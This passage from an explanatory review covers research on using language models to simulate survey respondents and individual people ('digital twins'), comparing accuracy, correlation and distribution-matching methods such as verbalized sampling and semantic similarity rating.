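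| Respondents | Correlation error | Consistency relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic and party profile only | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Same profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Life story | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Life story, made consistent as in step 3 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

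The new method produces far more consistent personas than the others with about the same correlation error, though not the lowest. At equal consistency, it had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Longer prompts don't explain the gain, because adding hobbies and routines to the prompts produced an error of 2.10.

The method needs real totals for each party, and the researcher must name every issue in advance. Step 3 was impossible with GPT-6.1-Sol because it provided no answer probabilities. With that model, the method beat simpler personas when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but not when they matched totals by party. In Qwen, the method reduced the exaggerated reaction to news messages from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four times the real effect. All three surveys were about US politics.

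Some of the improvement comes from the researchers' theory of public opinion and not from the language model. When they used a formula to apply the same random differences to Qwen's ordinary answers, the error at human-level consistency was 1.74, almost as low as the full method's 1.65. The formula helped very little with Gemma, so that model contributed something by working out what the described differences implied.

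Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested a simpler repair, adjusting the simulated answers to each question until the share giving each answer matched the real survey. They measured how far real people's full sets of 100 answers were from those of the most similar simulated respondent. A score of 1 means the simulated sample is as close to real people as another sample of real people would be.

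Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values, and the repair reduced this to between 1.13 and 1.15. Choosing answers at random, in proportion to how often real respondents gave them, scored 1.16 without a language model. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both of these methods and the repair had the advantage of using data from the same people they were compared with.

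### What a silicon sample can be used for

The evidence best supports using simulation to decide what to test on people. A charity with twenty draft appeals could simulate reactions to all of them, then run a real experiment on the five that did best. Exaggerated effects do little harm here if the model exaggerates them all about equally. The charity would still need the real experiment to measure how well the chosen appeals work.

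Language models may rank products much as people do. Suchecki and Florès cite work by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which researchers converted a model's written answers into ratings. The agreement between simulated and human rankings was about 90% of the agreement between people's own answers when a survey is repeated.

Piloting a questionnaire on simulated respondents is also reasonable, as Ku and colleagues suggest, as do Suchecki and Florès. If a simulated respondent misreads a question, the researcher can reread it and decide whether people might misread it too. But a question that the model reads correctly may still confuse people.

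Suchecki and Florès also consider comparisons between broad groups defensible, which seems to conflict with how often Chen and colleagues' models picked the wrong group. But the two studies measured different things. A model may roughly predict the typical answers of many kinds of people and still put groups in the wrong order when their answers are close. Such comparisons are safest when the real gap is large, but existing surveys have often already measured those gaps.

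Silicon samples are a poor choice for studying how much people differ, which of their opinions go together, or whether they have changed their minds. They are therefore unsuitable for most studies of polarization and for calculating how many people to survey. A researcher who only needs the percentage of a population that gives each answer could ask the model for it without simulating anyone.

Researchers are also tempted to simulate groups that are hard to recruit, but they have fewer real answers from these groups to check the results against.

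## Imitating one particular person

Two retired teachers of the same age, income and party can disagree about almost everything, and a silicon sample built from demographic profiles can't distinguish between them. Some researchers therefore build a "digital twin" by giving a model detailed data on one real person and asking it to answer as that person. In one large study, digital twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. In another, twins with access to more than 500 of a person's earlier answers were barely more accurate than a model with no information about the person.

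### A two-hour interview in the prompt

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and adding follow-up questions. The interviews covered their life story and their views on matters such as policing, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

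In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park says the model is trying to "role-play as the person it just interviewed". He also compares it to a good friend or a therapist who can predict what someone would say, which is closer to an imagined-respondent prompt. An accuracy score can't show whether the model is role-playing the person or predicting what they would say.

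The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and attitudes. The simulations chose the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. People are not perfectly consistent either, so the researchers had the participants take the survey again two weeks later. They repeated 81.25% of their answers. The headline figure is the ratio of the two:

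68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85, or 85%.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency adjusts for questions on which people change their minds, but that consistency is not an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose someone says "yes" to a question 80% of the time. The probability that they give the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized score will be 0.8 / 0.68, or 118%.

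It also matters how well one could do without knowing anything about the person. The latest version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes this baseline, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from that version's results.

| Method | Same answer as the person | Relative to people's consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
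| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the normalized measure, without any language model. The last column shows how much of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency each method closes. Demographic facts hardly help, but the interview closes half the gap, so the simulations pick up a good deal about individuals.

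Interviews no longer seem to have an advantage over questionnaires. In the paper's 2024 version, interview-based agents scored 85%, while agents built from the participants' answers to other survey questions, personality tests and economic games scored 76%. But the researchers had tested the second kind on only 100 people. In the second version, released in April 2026 as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, interview-based agents scored 83% and survey-based agents scored 82%. The latest version also finds no significant difference between them.

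### Nineteen new studies

The second large study began with Twin-2K-500, a public data set of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). The questions covered personality, thinking ability, attitudes to money and well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and took people almost two and a half hours to answer. In a first test, the twins reached 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's own consistency. The 88% is slightly higher than the interview agents' figure, but the test did not compare the twins with personas based on demographics alone.

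Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, with the outcomes and main measures chosen in advance. The studies had 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and then answered the same new questions that the person did.

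Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. This method is more lenient than that of Park and colleagues, who counted exact matches, so the two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

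| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over no information, and did not improve it significantly over 14 demographic facts. It improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. If the people's answers and their twins' answers both followed a bell curve, a person whose twin scored above average would also score above average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

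The twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people. They also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments. The best version, GPT-4.1 with no randomness in its choice of words, reached a correlation of 0.232.

### How accuracy can hide differences between people

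If 75 out of 100 people answer "yes" to a survey question, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 75% of the time, but it can't identify the other 25. Its predictions never vary, so they don't correlate with people's answers.

Now suppose a second program predicts "no" for 20 people, and 10 of them do say "no". It makes 25 mistakes, because it misses 15 people who say "no" and wrongly picks 10 who say "yes". Its accuracy is also 75%, but the correlation between its predictions and the real answers is about 0.29. Only the second program would help a charity find people who might say "no".

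Correlation can also mislead, because it can rise without the predictions getting any closer to people's actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with more information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. For this question in the actual study, the extra information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

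Researchers can also calculate a correlation in two ways. Peng and colleagues compared people with one another on the same question, whereas Park and colleagues, according to Peng's team, compared each person's answers across questions. The second method can give a high correlation even when the simulations don't distinguish between people. If nearly everyone rates themselves as more agreeable than anxious, a twin that does the same will match the pattern for almost anyone. This helps explain why, in the latest version of Park's study, simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality scores even though their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample average for everyone.

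### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors after seeing the main results, and describe five.

They call the first insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information, but 0.252 from the real person's answer. Some of this is unavoidable, because people's answers reflect passing moods and slips that no twin could predict.

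The twins also relied on stereotypes. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of personas given just the 14 demographic facts. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*, a twin tends to answer as an average woman rather than a particular one. But the full and demographic versions share a model and those 14 facts, so one would expect their answers to be fairly close.

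Representation bias means that the twins imitate some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A company that tested a product on twins could therefore get less reliable answers about its poorer customers.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more accepting of employers using algorithms to hire staff than their human counterparts were, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They were also more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone. These answers may reflect the Assistant's views, although they could also come from the training text.

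Finally, the twins were too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not, like the unnaturally accurate characters in earlier simulations. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. People also tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. In the classic experiment, as with Milgram's study, the model was probably repeating the published result, so a researcher who tested twins only on famous studies would have missed the problem.

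### Where the two studies disagree

The figures of 85% and 0.2 are compatible because they measure different things. The 85% is relative to people's consistency and includes correct answers that come from simply giving common responses, while the 0.2 measures only how well the twins distinguish between people. The Columbia twins also scored 88% on the first kind of measure in their original test.

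The studies disagree about how much personal data adds to demographics. In Park's study, it raised the share of matching answers from 60.4% to 72.8%, whereas in Peng's the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Park's larger gain is unlikely to come mainly from a better model, because the 2024 agents were already right almost as often as agents using the latest models and the same interviews, and newer models didn't make Peng's twins more accurate.

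The questions are a more likely reason. General Social Survey questions about religion or work are close to what people discuss when they tell their life story. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng's twins, by contrast, had to use answers to personality tests and puzzles to predict reactions to a particular headline or job advertisement.

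Park's results support this explanation. The participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for simulations based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Apparently, a two-hour conversation about someone's life contains little information about how that person will play, or the model can't use it.

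Peng and colleagues tried to distinguish those two possibilities using XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program. They trained it on the same earlier answers plus some participants' answers to the new question, then had it predict the remaining participants' answers. Even after training on 650 people, its correlation with the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which hadn't seen anyone's answer to the new question, matched the correlation of a version trained on about 180 people, but the accuracy of one trained on only about 75. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the data, since 500 answers to other questions may not contain enough information to predict these outcomes well.

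The latest version of Park's study also tests for the Columbia distortions. Using both interviews and surveys instead of demographics alone closed about half the gap between simulations and people on most measures. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%. Simulations based on demographics agreed with an impersonal simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, those figures were 64% and 73%, so using a language model does not inevitably cause insufficient individuation.

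The simulations with the fullest data still had other distortions. They exaggerated effects in five social science experiments by a median factor of 4.9, and in the economic games they were no less rational than simulations based on demographics.

A fairer comparison would give both kinds of twins both sets of questions. Peng and colleagues have published their data, but access to individual responses in Park's study is restricted to protect participants' privacy.

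### Predicting later answers from Dutch households

A test with Dutch data falls between the two. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same households for many years. They built twins from 34 background facts and the answers people gave before 2023, then had the twins predict the same people's later answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on two tasks, drawing 500 people for each.

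In one task, the twins predicted a person's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, on subjects such as health, work and politics, from that person's answers to earlier one-off surveys. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with the background facts, and 53.1% with a written profile and the most relevant earlier answers. Gemini had the best result, 53.6%. The twins were not given earlier answers to the regular questionnaires, so a researcher who had those might do better just by repeating them.

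The twins improved more on the overall distribution of answers. On a measure where 0 means the simulated and real distributions are identical, GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.530 to 0.306. However, a model asked the same question 500 times with no personal information tends to give much the same answer each time. Almost any variation between personas would bring such a narrow distribution closer to the real one, whether or not each twin answered like the person it imitated.

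Jia and colleagues also sorted the people into groups with similar answers and checked whether their twins formed the same groups. A score of 1 would mean the groups were identical, and 0 would mean they overlapped no more than by chance. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model and profile scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133. A company looking for distinct types of customer could therefore find types among the twins that don't exist among its customers.

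The twins were least accurate on questions where opinions varied and for people who gave unusual answers, which is where information about the individual should matter most. Accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household. Peng's findings on representation bias concerned education, income, politics and religion, so the two results don't conflict.

### Whether more detail helps

A longer profile won't necessarily be better if its value depends on how closely it relates to the question. Peng's twins did about as well with a summary of 13,000 characters as with the full 128,000. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the share of matching answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

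Predictions can be less accurate when a persona has more detail. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of customers' behavior in several industries. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles generated by a program and 50.7% for those written by experts.

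In the internal representations of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas fell from 14.4 to 5.9 as the researchers added attributes such as education, background and decision-making style. Longer prompts alone did not explain the fall. The model seems to blend many attributes into a more generic persona, so the details that should distinguish two people partly cancel out.

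But the customer profiles described ideal types of customer, not the individuals whose behavior the model had to predict. If a profile describes a typical buyer as ambitious and keen on hiking, but most actual buyers are neither, the extra detail is wrong. The comparison therefore can't show that true details about a real person would make its predictions worse.

Details that a model makes up can also push simulated opinions in one direction. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers. A likely reason is that a model asked to turn "a 60-year-old man from Ohio" into a life story fills the gaps with plausible or appealing traits, then answers in keeping with them. Park's study, where the details came from the participants, found almost no political drift. Simulations based on demographics were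 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and those based on interviews and surveys were 0.01 too conservative.

Models can learn to cope with incomplete profiles, which are common in real data. *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* (Choi) describes a training method for HumanLM, a model that writes the replies particular Reddit users might give to posts about moral dilemmas. Each user's profile has five parts: demographics, interests, values, way of communicating, and statistics. During training, each part had a 60% chance of being left out, so the model saw two parts on average. If the parts dropped out independently, it saw none in about 8% of examples.

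This raised HumanLM's score by 15% even when the full profile was available. With only one part of the profile, the model kept 86% to 90% of its full score. The part on how the person communicates worked almost as well alone as the whole profile. When the researchers removed 90% of the lines from each part, the model still kept 92% of its score, compared with 84% for a version trained on complete profiles.

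One explanation is that complete profiles had let the model rely on a few convenient details, and hiding some of them forced it to learn from the rest. But a model that mostly ignored the profile would also lose little when parts of it were hidden. Choi's post gives no score for HumanLM with an empty profile, so we can't tell how much of the 92% depends on knowing anything about the person. The scores also come from another language model, Claude Haiku, which judged how well each reply matched the real user's views and feelings. A sensible reply that many users might have written could score well on such a test, just as guessing the most common answer does in a survey.

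## Asking for the spread of answers instead of one answer

A user can have a model answer a question many times as a member of a group and count the answers, or ask it once what share of the group would choose each option. In post-trained models, the two results often differ greatly. If a model's output were a mixture of the people it can imitate, they should agree, because enough draws from a mixture reveal its proportions.

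Suppose a town asks its residents how often a new bus should run, and 60% say every hour, 30% every half hour and 10% every 15 minutes. A model prompted 100 times to answer as one resident gives "every hour" 97 times, "every half hour" twice and "every 15 minutes" once. When the user instead asks what percentage of residents would give each answer, the model's estimates are 55%, 33% and 12%.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two such sets of shares are. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

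TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For the 100 separate answers, this gives

½(|0.97 − 0.60| + |0.02 − 0.30| + |0.01 − 0.10|) = ½(0.37 + 0.28 + 0.09) = 0.37,

and for the stated percentages

½(|0.55 − 0.60| + |0.33 − 0.30| + |0.12 − 0.10|) = ½(0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.05.

Halving the sum avoids counting each difference twice, since every extra answer for one option is missing from another. A distance of 0.37 means that 37 of the 100 answers would have to change to match the residents' views. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

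### Two hundred answers, all the same

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested both tasks, mainly on GPT-4o. They started with invented targets, such as telling the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate conversations. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so it was evidently using the instruction to pick a single answer. When told to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

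The model was no better at choosing at random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of conversations. When the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

In a test with five target distributions, answers requested one at a time had an average distance of 0.52 from the target. Asking for a list of 20 answers, or for the percentages themselves, reduced this to 0.03. Giving the percentages was easy, however, because the prompt already contained them. These tests show that the model can't sample from a distribution, but they don't show that it knows anything about people.

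The model wrote the 20 answers in almost the same order each time, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails, so the lists were not really samples either. When the researchers asked for a list of one answer, the error returned.

Five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had the same problem to different degrees. Claude gave 47 as its random number all 200 times, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of conversations. Across the five models and five targets, separate answers were off by more than 0.2 in 21 of 25 cases, but lists were never off by more than 0.05.

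### Odds of more than a million to one

A model gives each possible token a score before choosing one. The gap between two tokens' scores, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the odds between those tokens, so a gap of g nats means odds of eᵍ to 1. For a 70/30 split, the gap should be ln(70/30), or about 0.85 nats.

GPT-4o's gap for that target was 14.75 nats, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Without any instruction to split its answers, the model had preferred A by only 6.5 nats, or 665 to one, so asking for this mixture made its output more one-sided. The gap exceeded 14 nats (1.2 million to one) on two of the four targets for which Jang and colleagues report it, and was 3.75 and 9.21 nats (about 43 and 10,000 to one) on the other two.

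The gap in log-probability between the two answers is divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, the gap of 14.75 nats shrinks to about 7.4, which still means odds of 1,600 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, which would also make nonsense tokens likely.

Changing the prompt didn't help much. The researchers told the model how lopsided its earlier answers had been, named the bias and showed it 20 examples with the right proportions. The average distance stayed between 0.47 and 0.52. Each conversation is separate, so the model can't keep count of its answers and choose B more often after answering A 50 times.

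Step-by-step reasoning also failed. The researchers told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an option. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. The model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. On another target, its answer matched the number it had just written only 20% of the time. A second prompt asked the model to reason silently and reply with only the result. This was hardly a test of reasoning, because GPT-4o could not write out any steps.

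### How post-training narrows the answers

Base models come closer than post-trained models to the mixture that the simulator view describes. In three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance was about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their post-trained versions. In OLMo, the distance rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Further training a Qwen base model on code, but not on following instructions, did not increase the distance. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had also found that chat models put more excess probability on one option than their base models did.

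A training method that scores each answer separately does little to make a model vary its answers. Suppose an answer earns a point if it matches a randomly chosen person's answer, and 70% of people say A while 30% say B. A model that always says A earns the point 70% of the time, but a model that says A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose another cause, which is that people who rate a model's replies prefer familiar wording. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the more typical reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Under their model of training, when several answers are equally good, their probabilities become

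P(after training) ∝ P(base)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. If γ were 5, a 60/30/10 split would become roughly 97/3/0, much like the bus example.

Training on human preferences can't be the whole explanation. One of the three post-trained models was a Mistral model whose developers describe no such training, yet it was much worse than its base version. OLMo's answers also narrowed in the first stage of post-training, before the preference training.

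### One question against a hundred personas

Comparing a model's percentages with real survey data shows whether they reflect any knowledge of people. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. In one method, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 different personas, each with six attributes such as age, income and party. In the other, it gave the percentages for the whole population in a single reply, without personas.

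The personas' answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones, while the stated percentages were 0.22 away. Matching the personas to the people who had actually answered each question didn't help (0.48). Three smaller open models showed the same pattern, with distances of 0.44 to 0.53 for personas and 0.24 to 0.29 for percentages. On questions with two to four options, the percentages had a smaller advantage, with distances of 0.18 to 0.20 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for personas.

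The researchers also repeated some of the persona questions 50 times. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A profile with six attributes fits many people who disagree with one another, so giving it one fixed answer contributes to the variance collapse seen in simulated surveys, even though a single real person might also give the same answer every time.

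A distance of 0.22 is still large, since it puts 22 in every 100 people under the wrong option. Pew also publishes its results, so the model's training data may include some of them. The comparison is good evidence that asking for percentages works better than counting personas' answers, but weaker evidence that the percentages would be right for a new question.

For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the persona appeared in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones. Changing only spaces and punctuation had little effect. Varying the prompt improves the combined sample, but it does not make the individual personas more convincing, because their opinions still depend on details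 such as the order of the options.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling extends the request for percentages to open-ended tasks, where nobody has listed the options:

1. Ask for several responses, usually five, each with its probability.
2. For more variety, ask only for responses with a probability below some limit, such as 10%.
3. Repeat the request if more are needed, since quality drops when one reply has to contain too many.

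Zhang and colleagues tested asking for a spread of answers on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, this method made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time did. The increase was larger for more capable models. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method also brought the donations closer to the amounts real people gave.

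In another test, the researchers asked for the names of US states. Asking for one at a time mostly produced the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude instead stated a probability for each state, the averages over ten attempts were close to how often each name appears in a large collection of training text. A good text predictor should produce those frequencies, but they don't measure how many people live in each state. So a model that describes its training text accurately could still misrepresent the population in a survey.

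A user who only wants variety may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. Asking for probabilities as well raised Llama 8B's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. On the Pew questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for percentages (0.23 against 0.22), as expected, since the two requests are nearly identical.

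### Semantic similarity rating

Models also give too narrow a range of answers when they rate something from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, have the model write a reaction and convert it into a rating afterwards:

1. Give the model a persona and show it a product.
2. Ask for a short statement about whether it would buy the product.
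3. Convert the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
4. Compare it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating.
5. Give each rating a probability according to how similar its reference statement is, then combine the results for all the personas.

The researchers used the 57 personal-care surveys mentioned earlier, with 9,300 human answers. They measured similarity as 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the bus example, the 100 separate answers would score 0.63.

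When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Semantic similarity rating raised its similarity score from 0.26 to 0.88. It also raised the agreement between the simulated and real product rankings from 80% to 90% of the highest level that the noise in the human data allowed. When the model converted its own statements into ratings, the scores were in between, at 0.72 and 85%.

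Some of the improvement in spread comes from converting the statements into ratings. A single statement partly resembles several reference statements, so it produces a range of ratings even if every persona writes the same thing. The rankings are better evidence that the statements contain useful information. A conventional statistical program trained on half the surveys reached only 65% on the others.

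Another test shows why a realistic distribution isn't enough. Without demographic information, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the distribution of people's ratings even better, with a similarity of 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92% with the full personas to 50%. People had given almost every product an average rating near 4, so a model could match their ratings while hardly distinguishing one product from another.

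### Seeding the model with a random string

A model can also sample more faithfully if it first produces something to use as a source of randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to do this in three steps:

1. Write a long, complicated string of random characters.
2. Turn the whole string into a number, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after a division.
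3. Use that number to choose the answer.

For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If the target is 30% heads and 70% tails, remainders of 0 to 2 can stand for heads and the rest for tails, so the answer is tails.

The individual characters don't have to be very random. Suppose each character's code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of five such codes is odd 50.5% of the time, because the biases largely cancel out. A longer string brings this even closer to 50%, provided the model gets the arithmetic right.

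The researchers asked five models for 100 choices at a time and repeated this ten times for each target. The table shows the average total variation distance for two of the targets, with and without the random string.

| Model | 30/70 coin, no string | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine uneven options, no string | Nine uneven options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
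| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Ordinary random-number software scored 0.04 and 0.13, since 100 random choices rarely match a target exactly. The best models therefore did about as well as true random sampling can. The method also let DeepSeek-R1 roughly break even at rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns.

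These results qualify the finding that step-by-step reasoning can't fix the problem. GPT-4o failed when it had to write one random number, but did much better when it worked through a whole string.

The method still depends on the model using all of the string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 of the 1,000 attempts, it used only the first character to choose between heads and tails, and nearly always got tails. Strings of about 24 characters worked best for DeepSeek-R1, probably because longer ones led to more arithmetic mistakes. Some small models got worse at fair coin tosses with this method.

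In this test, the prompt stated the target percentages. A random string can help a model follow percentages, but it can't help the model work out what share of residents want an hourly bus. If the percentages are known, drawing the answers with ordinary software is more reliable. The string is more clearly useful for open-ended tasks, where software has no list to draw from. With it, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 distinct answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked for variety.

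### What percentages leave out

A set of percentages can't show which residents want the hourly bus, why they want it or how a particular resident would react to a higher fare. The user can ask for separate percentages for drivers and pensioners, but each is another estimate that may be wrong.

Percentages for separate questions also don't show which answers the same people give. If 60% of residents want a new bus and 60% want lower taxes, anywhere from 20% to 60% of them could want both. The user could ask the model for the share who want both, but a survey of ten questions with five options each has almost ten million possible sets of answers.

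Having the model play whole respondents doesn't reliably reproduce how a person's answers to different questions are related. In the comparison by Kumagae and Kaneko described earlier, the unadjusted personas resembled real people less than respondents created by drawing each answer independently from the real percentages.

Percentages are also only as good as the model's knowledge of the population. On the 25 Pew questions that GPT-4o described worst, its stated percentages had an average distance of 0.34 from the real ones. Personas did worse on the same questions (0.49), so they don't make up for missing knowledge. Nobody could have identified these questions without the survey results, because wrong percentages look as precise as right ones. A researcher can get some warning by first testing the model on questions that the same group has already answered, preferably in a survey too recent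 or obscure to be in the model's training data.
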